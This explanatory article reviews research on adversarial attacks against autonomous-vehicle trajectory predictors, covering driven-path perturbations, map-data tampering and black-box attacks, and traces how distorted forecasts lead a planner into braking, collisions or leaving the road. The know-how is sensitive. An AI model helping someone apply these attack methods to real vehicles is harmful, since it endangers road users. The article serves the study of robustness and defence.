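# How adversarially perturbed predictions affect autonomous-vehicle planning in simulation

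## How a self-driving system predicts, plans and is tested

Trajectory prediction is the part of a self-driving system that forecasts where other road users will be over the next few seconds, based on their recent positions and often a map. The car being studied, called the ego vehicle, plans its own path around this forecast. A wrong forecast can lead to a wrong plan, and some researchers provoke such errors deliberately. In *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) made small, physically possible changes to another vehicle's past path and found that a simulated ego vehicle could then collide or leave the road.

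Their experiments concern modular systems, in which separate programs handle prediction, planning and control. Ivanovic and Pavone (2021) describe the usual arrangement in *Rethinking Trajectory Forecasting Evaluation*. A learned model forecasts the paths of the agents around the ego vehicle, and a planner then uses those forecasts to find a smooth, collision-free path to a goal.

### One planning cycle

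Much of the research on prediction uses nuScenes, a public dataset of 1,000 driving scenes from Boston and Singapore. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) describes how it was made. Expert drivers manually drove two Renault Zoes fitted with sensors. Annotators then drew a three-dimensional box around each object for every half second of recording and gave the object an identity that persists through the scene. The sequence of a car's boxes forms its track, a record of its positions over time. The maps mark lanes and the drivable area to within about 10 centimetres.

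Suppose another car is travelling near the ego vehicle at 10 metres per second. On a real road, detection and tracking software would supply its recent positions; experiments on nuScenes use the annotated tracks instead. Cao and colleagues give the predictor the car's current position and the three before it, at half-second intervals. These four positions span a second and a half, and at this speed successive positions are 5 metres apart. (Conventions differ slightly, and *An Integrating Comprehensive Trajectory Prediction with Risk Potential Field Method* (2024) counts two seconds of history on the same dataset.) The predictor returns twelve future positions, also at half-second intervals, covering the next six seconds.

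Four past positions rarely determine what happens next. A car nearing a junction may go straight on or turn, and its track can look the same in both cases until late in the approach. Many models therefore output several possible futures, each with a probability.

The planner takes these futures, the map and the ego vehicle's own state and searches for a path, often by minimising a cost function, which gives each candidate plan a number that rises with its undesirable features. In a toy example by Ivanovic and Pavone, the cost adds up the squared distance to the goal, the squared control effort and two terms that grow as the ego vehicle nears another agent's current position or predicted next position. Changing the predicted position can therefore change which path has the lowest cost. A model predictive control (MPC) planner optimises a short sequence of controls against such a cost, carries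 out the beginning of the sequence and then optimises again. *An Integrating Comprehensive Trajectory Prediction with Risk Potential Field Method* uses an MPC planner that plans 4 seconds ahead, in 80 steps of 50 milliseconds.

A controller then turns the chosen path into motion. In the simulator of nuPlan (2023), a planning benchmark from Motional, a tracking controller uses the planned path as a reference to steer the simulated car and produce its state at the next time step, so the path the car drives can differ somewhat from the plan.

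In the next cycle, each track gains a new position and loses its oldest, the predictor runs again, and the planner may discard its previous plan. A wrong forecast therefore does harm only if it lasts long enough, or comes at a bad enough moment, for the ego vehicle to act on it.

### Scoring a prediction

The most popular scores compare the predicted positions with the positions the road user went on to occupy. Write $y^t$ for the true position at future step $t$, $\hat{y}^t$ for the predicted one and $T$ for the number of steps, here twelve. The average displacement error (ADE) and the final displacement error (FDE) are

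$$\text{ADE} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}^t - y^t \rVert, \qquad \text{FDE} = \lVert \hat{y}^T - y^T \rVert .$$

In another example, the car again travels straight at 10 metres per second. The predictor gets the speed right but places the car a further 0.25 metres to the left at each step, so the error grows from 0.25 metres at the first step to 3 metres at the twelfth. The FDE is 3 metres and the ADE is 1.625 metres.

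The same distances determine whether a prediction counts as a miss. Under the nuScenes convention, which *GC-GAT* (2025) still follows, a prediction is a miss if it is more than 2 metres from the true path at any step. The drifting prediction is a miss because it ends 3 metres away. A prediction that stayed 1.625 metres to the left at every step would have the same ADE but would not be a miss. The miss rate is the share of predictions in the whole test set that are misses, and it depends heavily on the threshold. When nuPlan scores planned paths, it allows 6, 8 and 16 metres at horizons of 3, 5 and 8 seconds, so miss rates from different benchmarks cannot be compared.

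Models that output several futures need a different treatment. If a model offers both "straight on" and "turn right" and the car goes straight on, the right turn was not necessarily a bad forecast. The usual remedy is to score only the best of the $K$ most probable futures:

$$\text{minADE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat{y}_k^t - y^t \rVert, \qquad \text{minFDE}_K = \min_{k \le K} \lVert \hat{y}_k^T - y^T \rVert .$$

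A set of futures counts as a miss only if every one of them strays too far. In symbols, with $d$ as the threshold, there is a miss when

$$\min_{k \le K}\ \max_{t}\ \lVert \hat{y}_k^t - y^t \rVert \ge d .$$

This last formula comes from *Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving based on Multi-Head Attention* (2020), which also gives the reason for taking the minimum: a model should not lose marks for plausible futures that happened not to occur. (Whether a distance of exactly 2 metres counts varies from paper to paper and hardly matters.)

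Suppose the model in the example now outputs three futures: the leftward drift, with a probability of 60%; a path that stays in the lane but falls behind the true car by 10 centimetres per step, with 30%; and a right turn that ends far away, with 10%. Scored on the most probable future alone, the model has an ADE of 1.625 metres, an FDE of 3 metres and a miss. Scored on the best of the three, it has a minADE of 0.65 metres, a minFDE of 1.2 metres and no miss. The planner cannot identify the best future in advance. If it relies on the most probable one, it uses a forecast with a final error of 3 metres, although the benchmark score is 1.2 metres.

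Real errors are similar in size. Cao and colleagues tested AgentFormer, a transformer-based predictor, on the 150 validation scenes of nuScenes. With a map and no attack, it had an ADE of 1.83 metres, an FDE of 3.81 metres and a miss rate of 28.2%.

None of these scores depends on the direction of the error. If the predicted car had drifted right, away from the ego vehicle, every number above would be the same, but the planner would have had much less need to brake or swerve. Ivanovic and Pavone therefore proposed planning-aware metrics, which weight each error by its influence on the ego vehicle's plan. Averages cause a related problem. Muñoz Sánchez, Elfring and colleagues (2022) point out in *Scenario-based Evaluation of Prediction Models for Automated Vehicles* that a model can be accurate on average across a crowded street and still get wrong the one pedestrian who is about to step in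 front of the car.

The off-road rate uses the map instead of the true future. *Context-Aware Scene Prediction Network (CASPNet)* (2022) defines it as the share of predicted paths that do not lie wholly inside the drivable area:

$$\text{off-road rate} = \frac{n_{\text{off}}}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of predicted paths and $n_{\text{off}}$ the number that leave the drivable area at some point. Other papers count points rather than paths, and *Vehicle trajectory prediction works, but not everywhere* (2021) reports a "hard" rate (scenarios with at least one off-road point) beside a "soft" one (the share of points that are off the road). The choice can change the figure a good deal. If two of ten predicted paths leave the road, each for the last three of its twelve points, the rate by paths is 20% and the rate by points is 5%.

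The off-road rate concerns the predicted paths of other vehicles, whereas an off-road departure occurs when the ego vehicle itself leaves the drivable area in a simulation. The two are easy to confuse, partly because the phrase "drivable area compliance" is used for both predictions and driving. In *Motion Prediction using Trajectory Sets and Self-Driving Domain Knowledge* (2020), it means the share of predictions that stay on the road, while in nuPlan it is a score for the ego vehicle's own driving. A high off-road rate may well make an off-road departure more likely, but only an experiment that includes a planner can test this.

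### What an adversarial perturbation is

An ordinary prediction error comes from whatever the traffic happens to do. An adversarial perturbation is a small, bounded change to an observed path, chosen to make the prediction as wrong as possible. In simplified form, with $\mathcal{P}$ for the predictor, $X$ for the observed past path and $\delta$ for the change to it, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \mathcal{P}(X+\delta)^t - y^t \rVert \quad \text{with } \lVert \delta \rVert \le \epsilon .$$

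The attack maximises only the ADE, which does not include the ego vehicle's plan. A collision that follows such an attack is therefore a by-product of a bad forecast rather than the attacker's objective.

A simple example shows why a small $\delta$ might be enough. Suppose a predictor draws a straight line through the last two positions, recorded half a second apart, and extends it. Shifting the earlier position sideways by half a metre adds a sideways speed of 1 metre per second, so after six seconds the predicted car is 6 metres to the side of where it should be, perhaps two lanes over. Learned predictors use the whole history and often the map, and may not react as simply, but they too have to infer motion from a handful of widely spaced points.

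The bound $\epsilon$ keeps the comparison fair. If the attacker could change the past path without limit, the behaviour itself would be different, and a different forecast would be correct. Cao and colleagues set their tolerance at 1 metre. They call this half a lane width, but most traffic lanes are wider than 2 metres, so the limit is stricter than that description suggests. Their optimisation applies the tolerance as a penalty that grows with the deviation rather than as a hard limit. They also keep acceleration and curvature within limits taken from vehicle dynamics. These limits matter because the attacker in their scenario drives a car along the altered path, which the ego vehicle's sensors observe correctly, rather than tampering with the ego vehicle's data.

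They also assume a white-box attack, which is computed with full knowledge of the prediction model. Their attacker even knows the past and future paths of everyone in the scene, which no real driver could know. They chose this assumption to find out what a powerful adversary could do, and it makes their results closer to a worst case than to an estimate of everyday risk.

### Three kinds of test

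Researchers can feed a perturbed path into a predictor and stop there, or they can let a vehicle drive on the result.

In a *dataset evaluation*, researchers score the predictions against recorded traffic, and no vehicle acts on them. ADE, FDE, miss rate and off-road rate all come from these tests. The ego vehicle follows the path the human driver took in the recording, so the test can show that a forecast got worse but cannot produce a crash.

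In a *single-plan run*, the simulated ego vehicle makes one prediction and one plan, then follows that plan to its end. Cao and colleagues use six-second plans. A crash is possible in this kind of run, but the test is harsh because the ego vehicle cannot change its plan even when the other car clearly does not move as predicted.

A *replanning run* restores that ability. The ego vehicle predicts and plans again at short intervals, which are half a second in the experiments of Cao and colleagues. nuPlan runs its simulations at ten steps per second for up to 15 seconds. One bad forecast may do no harm, because the next one can correct it. The attacker has to spoil several forecasts in a row with a single continuous path, so Cao and colleagues optimise theirs against six consecutive predictions.

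"Closed-loop" generally refers to runs with replanning, but "open-loop" has two meanings. In nuPlan's open-loop challenge, the organisers compare each proposed plan with the path the expert human drove, and the plan never alters the state of the simulation, so this is a dataset evaluation applied to a planner. Cao and colleagues use "open-loop" for their single-plan runs, in which the ego vehicle does move and can hit something. An "open-loop" result may therefore be a distance in metres or a count of collisions.

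In simulations that use *log replay*, the other road users repeat their recorded motion whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes hard for no good reason, a replayed car behind it will drive into it, even though a human driver might have stopped. Partly for this reason, nuPlan counts only collisions that are the ego vehicle's fault. *Reactive traffic* responds to the ego vehicle. In nuPlan's most demanding challenge, the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, which sets a car's speed according to the gap to the vehicle ahead, but pedestrians still replay their recorded paths.

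The term "closed-loop" describes the ego vehicle's planning and does not specify the kind of traffic around it. Cao and colleagues used log replay for traffic in both their single-plan and replanning runs.

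## How small changes in a vehicle's past path distort its predicted future

Researchers have chosen different errors for the attacker to maximise and different rules to keep the altered path close to the original, and the size of the reported errors depends heavily on these choices. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, presented what they describe as the first attack of this kind on the predictors of self-driving cars. Their attacker drives a car near the ego vehicle along a path that solves

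$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{j=1}^{L} E\big(\mathcal{P}(X_j+\delta_j),\,Y_j\big).$$

Here $L$ is the number of consecutive predictions the attacker wants to spoil. For each prediction $j$, $X_j$ is the stretch of past path the predictor uses, $\delta_j$ is the change to that stretch, and $Y_j$ is the true future. If $L=1$ and the error $E$ is the ADE, this is the problem from the previous section.

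Zhang and colleagues also let $E$ be the FDE or the average deviation in one chosen direction:

$$D = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}(\hat{y}^t-y^t)\cdot r^t,$$

where $r^t$ is an arrow of length one that points left, right, forwards or backwards from the car's direction of travel. The prediction in the earlier example, which drifted a further 0.25 metres to the left at each step, has a leftward deviation of 1.625 metres and a forward deviation of zero. An attacker who wants to fake a lane change needs a sideways deviation towards the ego vehicle's lane, and one who wants to fake braking needs a backward deviation.

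Zhang and colleagues let each past position move by at most 1 metre. Lanes in these datasets are about 3.7 metres wide and cars about 1.7 metres, so a car in the middle of its lane has 1 metre to spare on each side. They also limit speed, acceleration and the rate at which acceleration changes to within three standard deviations of the dataset's average. If a perturbation breaks any of these limits, they scale the whole perturbation down until it meets them all.

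### The errors reported in 2022

Zhang and colleagues tested three predictors. FQA uses only positions, GRIP++ adds each vehicle's heading, and Trajectron++ adds vehicle dynamics and, optionally, a map. They ran all three on two urban datasets (Apolloscape and nuScenes) and a motorway dataset (NGSIM), with 100 scenes from each. When the attacker had to distort only one prediction, the average displacement error (ADE) rose by a mean of 167% and the final displacement error (FDE) by 150%. Attacks aimed at sideways deviation produced an average of 2.03 metres, and those aimed at deviation along the road produced 3.84 metres.

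In 62.2% of attacks, the average deviation exceeded 1.85 metres. The threshold is half a lane width because a prediction with that much average sideways error probably ends in the wrong lane. But the 62.2% seems to include deviations along the road as well, and a car predicted 2 metres too far ahead is still in its own lane, so the share of attacks that would fake a lane change may well be lower.

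The attack was weaker under stricter conditions. Zhang and colleagues tested those conditions only on Apolloscape, so the right comparison is Apolloscape's own baseline, not the overall averages.

| Attack on Apolloscape | Rise in ADE | Rise in FDE | Average sideways deviation | Average deviation along the road | Deviations above 1.85 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prediction, 1 m bound | 239% | 206% | 2.49 m | 6.31 m | 53.6% |
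| All predictions over 3 seconds, 1 m bound | 142% | 127% | 0.95 m | 1.55 m | 22% |
| One prediction, 0.2 m bound | 86% | 80% | 1.31 m | 1.40 m | 27% |

Three seconds of Apolloscape data contain six predictions, each based on six past positions. An attacker who could target each prediction separately would have 36 positions to choose. But the histories overlap, so one continuous path has only 11 positions, and one that distorts the first prediction may not distort the next. The three-second result is the most relevant to a car that keeps replanning. The average sideways deviation is only about a quarter of a lane width, although in one scenario a three-second attack caused the ego vehicle's planning logic to select hard braking.

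Perhaps more surprisingly, a car that never strays more than 0.2 metres from its original path can still nearly double the prediction error.

When Zhang and colleagues removed half or all of the other road users from the scenes, the error under attack did not visibly change, so the attacked car's own path seems to determine most of that error.

### Making the altered path drivable

Cao and colleagues objected that a real car could not drive some of these paths. Part of the problem is that the recorded positions are so far apart in time. Acceleration has to come from differences between positions, and if one position moves by $\delta$ while its neighbours stay put, the implied acceleration at that point changes by

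$$\frac{2\delta}{\Delta t^2},$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time between positions. At half-second intervals, a shift of 1 metre changes it by 8 metres per second squared. Cao and colleagues put the limit of a top sports car at about 10. The half-second gaps can also hide a turn that is too sharp for any car.

They also argued that limits taken from dataset statistics are too loose, since recorded accelerations in nuScenes exceed 20 metres per second squared. This criticism is only partly fair. Zhang and colleagues list nuScenes limits of 2.55 metres per second squared along the road and 0.94 across it, which an ordinary car can reach, although their Apolloscape limit along the road is 9.9, which few cars can reach. A more serious gap is that they did not limit curvature, which depends directly on how far the driver turns the wheel.

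Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by altering the driver's controls instead of the positions. They use a bicycle model, which treats the car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel. If the car has position $(p_x, p_y)$, heading $\theta$ and speed $v$, and the driver chooses the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$ (one divided by the turning radius), then after a short time $\Delta t$

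$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t, \qquad \theta' = \theta + v\kappa\,\Delta t,$$
$$p_x' = p_x + v\cos\theta\,\Delta t, \qquad p_y' = p_y + v\sin\theta\,\Delta t.$$

If the controls stay within a car's abilities, so does the path. The method first reconstructs a dense, drivable path through the four recorded positions and then searches for the most damaging change to its controls. In simplified form, and with signs chosen so that the attacker wants a large value, it maximises

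$$E - \alpha\,C_{\text{near}} - \beta\,C_{\text{dev}} - \gamma\,C_{\text{dyn}}.$$

$E$ is the prediction error. $C_{\text{near}}$ grows as the altered path approaches other road users, $C_{\text{dev}}$ grows as it departs from the original path, and $C_{\text{dyn}}$ penalises implausible motion. The weights $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set the importance of each penalty.

Very little steering might be enough to distort a prediction. Suppose a car travelling at 10 metres per second follows a curve with a radius of 100 metres for half a second. This gentle steering, with a sideways acceleration of 1 metre per second squared, moves the car about 12 centimetres to the side and changes its heading by 0.05 radians, or about 3 degrees. A predictor that extended the new heading in a straight line for six seconds would place the car 3 metres to the side of its lane centre. Learned predictors may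 react less strongly, but a brief correction can still look like the start of a manoeuvre.

Cao and colleagues then repeated the earlier attack with realistic limits, including one on curvature, and most of its effect disappeared. For AgentFormer with a map, the original attack raised the ADE from 1.83 to 2.34 metres, and 10% of its paths broke the curvature limit. The constrained attack broke no limits and raised the ADE to only 1.88 metres. Without a map, the constrained attack left the ADE unchanged at 2.20 metres.

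It would be wrong to conclude that drivable paths are harmless, because the new attack also broke no limits and did far more damage:

| Predictor | ADE | FDE | Miss rate | Off-road rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentFormer with map | 1.83 → 3.39 m | 3.81 → 5.75 m | 28.2% → 44.0% | 4.7% → 10.4% |
| AgentFormer without map | 2.20 → 3.81 m | 4.82 → 6.01 m | 35.0% → 49.8% | 7.3% → 13.3% |
| Trajectron++ with map | 1.88 → 3.20 m | 4.10 → 8.56 m | 35.1% → 57.2% | 7.9% → 15.9% |
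| Trajectron++ without map | 2.10 → 3.58 m | 5.00 → 9.36 m | 41.1% → 76.8% | 9.6% → 17.8% |

The older attack may have failed partly because it searches less well under tight limits. It shrinks the whole perturbation whenever one part breaks a rule, and Cao and colleagues ran it for 30 optimisation steps, while Zhang and colleagues allowed up to 100. Only about one path in ten originally broke the curvature limit, so those paths alone probably don't explain the drop.

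The off-road rate more than doubled for AgentFormer with a map. This rate covers only the predicted paths of other vehicles, but Cao and colleagues also measured how the errors affected the ego vehicle's plan.

A drivable path may still look strange or break traffic rules. In the *Supplementary Material* to *AdvDO*, Cao, Xiao and colleagues report showing five people with driving licences 50 altered paths drawn on a map. On average, the participants judged 2.2 of the 50 to break a rule. This is somewhat reassuring, but the panel was small, and a path that obeys every rule can still look odd to a driver or be flagged as unusual by monitoring software.

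### Why the latest position matters most

Cao and colleagues ran their attack in two versions. The version in the table keeps the start of the past path fixed and lets the car's current state (its position and motion) change. The other keeps the current state fixed and alters only the path before it. For AgentFormer with a map, the second version raised the ADE to 2.23 metres, compared with 3.39 metres for the first, so about three quarters of the added error depended on changing the car's current state.

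Gibson, Babazadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Hacking Predictors Means Hacking Cars*, traced this to how the predictors work. Trajectron++ starts a model of vehicle motion from the current position and velocity. AgentFormer predicts relative positions, then uses the current state to convert them back into map coordinates. In both models, an error in the current state carries over into the whole forecast. When they altered one input at a time, almost all of the sensitivity to the past path came from the latest position and velocity. Their alterations were very large (half of each input's range, or 40 metres for positions), so the results rank the inputs but are a poor guide to how much damage a 1-metre change would do.

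Moving the current position can also inflate the error figures. If the position moves 1 metre to the left and the forecast moves with it, the ADE can rise by up to 1 metre, because the forecast is still compared with the original future. The prediction of the car's motion is no worse than before, since a real car that had moved 1 metre to the left would also start its future from there.

### When the future path must stay possible too

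Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) designed their attack to address this problem. In their example, a driver plans to turn left but tries to make the ego vehicle's predictor forecast something else. If the altered past leaves the driver's car unable to make the turn, a forecast that it will not turn is correct. A fair test therefore has to alter the past and the future together and check that the driver can still complete the original manoeuvre.

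Researchers attacked Trajectron++ on 1,024 left turns made by 16 people in a driving simulator, in front of or behind an oncoming automated car. The attacks could shift the turning car's past path by up to 0.9 metres. In the strictest version, its future path also had to stay within 0.9 metres of the original route, though the car could travel along it somewhat earlier or later. The table shows attacks meant to maximise the average displacement error (ADE).

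| What the attacker could alter | ADE | Average acceleration needed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.115 m | 0.5 m/s² |
| Past positions, with no physical limits | 4.045 m | 53.4 m/s² |
| Past positions, with limits from dataset statistics | 3.073 m | 49.4 m/s² |
| Controls, with no position limit on the future | 1.030 m | 1.7 m/s² |
| Controls, with the future path close to the original | 0.250 m | 0.9 m/s² |

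An acceleration of 50 metres per second squared is about five times that of gravity, and no car can produce it. The figures are so extreme partly because the positions here are only 0.1 seconds apart, so by the formula above, a shift of 20 centimetres changes the implied acceleration by 40 metres per second squared. The limits from dataset statistics hardly helped. Schumann and colleagues suggest this is because the recordings include several collisions, whose violent accelerations loosen the limits.

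Requiring the car's altered path to be drivable therefore removes most of the error, and requiring its future to remain possible removes most of the rest. The final ADE is still about twice the original, but the difference is 13.5 centimetres. This may understate what an attacker could do. When Schumann and colleagues maximised the FDE under the same limits, the ADE was 0.581 metres, more than twice as high as when they maximised the ADE itself, so the search for the highest ADE had evidently missed a worse path. The forecasts also covered only 1.2 seconds, and errors have more time to grow over the six seconds used with nuScenes.

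They also designed an attack that hides a coming collision. The attacker wants the forecast to look just as it would have without an attack, while the car goes on to hit the ego vehicle. With drivable controls, 72.3% of the altered paths ended in a collision with the ego vehicle's recorded path, but only 1.8% of the predicted futures contained one. The past path moved by at most 7.4 centimetres on average, and the ADE, measured against the original future, was 0.123 metres, almost the same as with no attack.

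This is less clearly a failure of the predictor. In these runs the future path had no position limit, so the driver could approach almost normally and then steer or accelerate into the ego vehicle. The predictor received nearly the same past positions as in the harmless case, and no model could reliably distinguish the two cases from those alone. The ego vehicle also followed its recorded path and could not react. The result is better read as a limit on what any forecast from past positions can guarantee, and as an example of danger that the ADE does not measure.

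### Accuracy, maps and neighbouring cars

The predictor that is most accurate in normal traffic can lose its lead under attack. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, Trajectron++ had the lowest error on all three datasets before the attack. Under attack, FQA did better on Apolloscape and NGSIM. FQA relies mainly on the last two positions, so changes to earlier ones have little effect on it. Trajectron++ draws on more features of the path, many of which the attacker can influence.

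The table from Cao and colleagues shows a similar reversal, but only in ADE. With a map and no attack, AgentFormer had a slightly lower ADE than Trajectron++ (1.83 against 1.88 metres), but under attack it had a higher one (3.39 against 3.20). Its FDE under attack was still much lower than that of Trajectron++ (5.75 against 8.56 metres), as was its miss rate, so which model counts as more robust depends on the measure.

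Maps help because the attacker cannot change the road layout by driving differently. A predictor that gives some weight to the lanes gives less to the altered path. Zhang and colleagues found that a map lowered the ADE of Trajectron++ by 22% on normal paths and by 31% on altered ones. In the AdvDO experiments, attacked predictors with a map had lower errors than those without one, partly because their errors were lower before the attack. The attack added 1.56 metres to AgentFormer's ADE with a map and 1.61 without, and it added 1.32 and 1.48 metres to that of Trajectron++.

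An altered path can also worsen the forecasts of other cars, since predictors model how road users respond to one another. When Cao and colleagues measured this separately, forecasts for the other road users had an ADE of 2.03 metres with AgentFormer and 1.98 with Trajectron++, not far above the 1.83 and 1.88 metres that the two models with maps scored before any attack. The forecast for the altered car worsened more, which makes sense because its past feeds directly into its own prediction. AgentFormer's forecast for that car changed more than Trajectron++'s did. Cao and colleagues suggest this is because AgentFormer's design lets any road user's past directly affect any other's future.

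### Altering the map instead

The protection a map offers depends on its accuracy. In *Robustness of Trajectory Prediction Models Under Map-Based Attacks*, Zheng, Ying and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who makes small changes only to the map data that the ego vehicle downloads. Unlike an attacker who drives dangerously, this one needs access to a data server but does not have to be on the road.

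The experiments covered four predictors on nuScenes. Trajectron++ and AgentFormer receive the map as an image, while PGP and LaPred receive it as a set of points along the lanes. An attacker with full knowledge of the model, changing each pixel by at most 3% of the brightness range, raised the average displacement error (ADE) of the image-based predictors by 83% on average and the final displacement error (FDE) by 109%. Small shifts in the lane points raised the errors of PGP and LaPred by 55% and 98%. These scores use the best of ten predicted futures, so the attack made even the best one worse.

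Attacks without access to the model's internals were much weaker, raising the ADE by only 16% for image-based maps and 24% for lane points. The main range that Zheng and colleagues report, 29% to 110%, comes from averaging strong and weak attacks for each predictor.

Gibson and colleagues also found that tiny changes to a map image could make predictions less accurate. In one scene, a change too faint to see raised Trajectron++'s error from 1.34 to 4.79 metres. They suggest this happens because a map image contains so many inputs. Four past positions are only eight numbers, but a 100-by-100-pixel map image has 10,000 values in each layer, so many tiny changes can add up.

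How a model processes the map also affects how much an attack degrades its predictions. LaPred first passes its lane points through a layer that combines neighbouring points. When Zheng and colleagues removed this layer and retrained the model, attacks raised ADE by 108% instead of 55% on a ten-scene subset. For image-based maps, a simple filter that cleans up small details removed nearly all of the damage.

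### How much the attacker needs to know

An attacker does not seem to need full knowledge of the predictor or of everyone's future movements to raise the prediction error. Zhang and colleagues replaced the true future paths of other road users with predicted ones in 75 Apolloscape scenes, and the resulting errors were still 95% as large. They also found that an attack that could only query the predictor and see its output worked about as well as the white-box attack, though it needed larger changes to the path. Trial and error can find a good solution because there are so few positions to adjust.

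An attacker could also prepare a path on one model and use it against another. In the same study, 90% of such transferred paths raised the second model's error, though by widely varying amounts. Paths designed for other models produced 61% to 65% of the original error when used on FQA, but only about 16% on Trajectron++. Cao and colleagues found that at least 77% of the added error carried over between versions of the same predictor with and without a map. They compared increases in error, whereas Zhang and colleagues compared total errors, so the two sets of percentages are not directly comparable.

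*DTP-Attack* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2026) requires even less knowledge of the predictor. It uses only a yes-or-no answer on whether a forecast's error exceeds a set amount. The method starts with a past path that fools the predictor and gradually moves it closer to the original, as long as it still fools the predictor. On nuScenes and Apolloscape, it multiplied prediction errors by 1.9 to 4.2. In 41% to 81% of attempts, it changed the past path by less than 0.45 metres and still shifted the forecast enough to suggest a different manoeuvre, such as a turn.

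Two assumptions make this attack less practical. The attacker must know or guess the car's true future, because the yes-or-no answer depends on it, and must be able to query the predictor many times. The method also assumes that a path close to the original will be realistic, so it sets no explicit limits on acceleration or steering. That assumption failed in the left-turn experiments, where changes averaging about 20 centimetres required impossible accelerations. The problem is milder in nuScenes, where positions are half a second apart. Moving a single position by 0.45 metres changes the implied acceleration by 3.6 metres per second squared, which a car may be able to manage.

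The predictors in that study include Trajectron++ (2020) and GRIP++ (2019), so it is better evidence about new attacks than about new predictors. *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction* (Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues, 2026) states that even state-of-the-art predictors remain highly vulnerable to mild perturbations. The defence it evaluates made several models more robust on several datasets. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, covers altered paths and corrupted maps alongside newer attacks on planners that use language models. The weakness therefore persists in models newer than those in which researchers first found it. But the 2022 percentages measure those earlier models under those limits, and the left-turn results suggest that stricter rules about what a car can do next would have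 lowered many of the percentages.

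## How a wrong prediction becomes a wrong manoeuvre

A planner selects the candidate plan with the best score, so a forecast error changes the manoeuvre only if it changes which plan scores best. A small error can therefore change the manoeuvre even when a larger one would not. The new manoeuvre depends on which other plans are available and how they score.

### Where the forecast enters the planner

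Cao and colleagues connected their attacked predictors to two planners. The simpler one keeps to the centres of lanes. It comes from Rempe, Philion and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior*, who built it as a stand-in for the rule-based planners common in practical self-driving systems. It works in a loop:

1. Take from the map a set of smooth curves along the lanes that each vehicle might follow.
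2. Forecast the other vehicles' motion along those curves.
3. Generate candidate plans for the ego vehicle and estimate the probability that each one ends in a collision.
4. Among the plans whose collision probability is below a limit, choose the one that covers the most distance. If there are none, choose the plan least likely to collide.
5. Repeat after a short interval (a fifth of a second in Rempe and colleagues' own runs).

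A forecast changes the planner's choice only if it moves a plan's collision probability across the limit. Rempe and colleagues tried limits between 0.05 and 0.2. With a limit of 0.1, a forecast that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.09 does not rule the plan out, but one that raises it from 0.09 to 0.11 does. The original planner takes its forecasts from the lane curves, so an attack on a learned predictor can affect it only if it uses learned forecasts instead. Cao and colleagues presumably made that substitution.

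The nuScenes lane maps contain no information about changing lanes, so this planner cannot change lanes or swerve. A bad forecast can only make it slow down or speed up. It therefore never leaves the road, but it cannot dodge an oncoming car. Cao and colleagues found that it collided more often than their second planner.

The second planner can move the car sideways. It samples paths from a conformal lattice, a grid of possible positions bent to follow the road, and then uses model predictive control (MPC) to plan the motion. The lattice design comes from *Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving with a Conformal Spatiotemporal Lattice* (McNaughton, Urmson and colleagues, 2011). The lattice search covers time as well as space, so the planner can follow a car, change lanes or swerve around an obstacle while other vehicles are moving. *Robust Trajectory Prediction against Adversarial Attacks*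 (2022) uses the same combination of lattice and MPC.

Cao and colleagues describe their version in a few sentences and give no cost terms or weights. Other planners show the usual ingredients, though. In *Differentiable Integrated Motion Prediction and Planning with Learnable Cost Function* (2022), the cost adds up weighted terms for efficiency, comfort, traffic rules and safety, and a neural network supplies the other road users' future positions. In simplified form, the cost of a plan $\pi$ is

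$$J(\pi) = \sum_i w_i\,c_i(\pi) + w_{\text{col}}\,c_{\text{col}}(\pi,\hat{y}).$$

The terms $c_i$ cover factors such as comfort and progress, and each $w$ is a weight. Only the last term contains the forecast $\hat{y}$, so an attacker who distorts $\hat{y}$ can change how dangerous a plan appears but not how uncomfortable it is or whether it leaves the road. The other terms largely determine which manoeuvre replaces the original plan.

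The planner in *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (2018) also chooses a path from a lattice. It adds up penalties for lack of smoothness, closeness to obstacles, distance from a guide line (usually the lane centre) and leaving the road, then picks the path with the lowest total. This choice also determines on which side the car passes an obstacle, so a modest change in the penalties can move the car from one side to the other.

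Planners can also treat forecasts as constraints, which rule out a plan however well it scores otherwise. *Closing the Loop* (Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues, 2025) describes planning as a search for the sequence of controls that minimises an objective function while obeying the car's physical limits and, optionally, avoiding other road users' predicted paths. A prediction error of a few centimetres can then rule out a plan that only just satisfied the constraint.

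### An illustrative example: keep the lane, brake or leave the road

Suppose a planner can stay on course, brake hard or leave the road. Staying on course has a penalty of 100 times the predicted collision probability. Braking hard has a penalty of 50 and leaving the road has a penalty of 40, and both avoid the predicted collision entirely. These numbers are invented for illustration.

| Plan | Cost at a predicted probability of 0.05 | Cost at a predicted probability of 0.6 |
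|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane | 5 | 60 |
| Brake hard | 50 | 50 |
| Leave the road | 40 | 40 |

With an accurate forecast, another car has a 5% chance of moving into the ego vehicle's path, and keeping the lane has by far the lowest expected penalty. A perturbed forecast raises that chance to 60%. Leaving the road now has the lowest expected penalty, so the ego vehicle does so to avoid a car that would very probably have stayed where it was. The optimisation worked correctly, but at the true probability the chosen plan has an expected penalty of 40, compared with 5 for keeping the lane.

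If the road edge is a hard constraint, the planner discards the off-road plan and compares the remaining plans, scored 60 and 50, so the car brakes hard instead. The constraint keeps the car on the road, but the prediction error now causes needless braking, which may surprise a driver behind.

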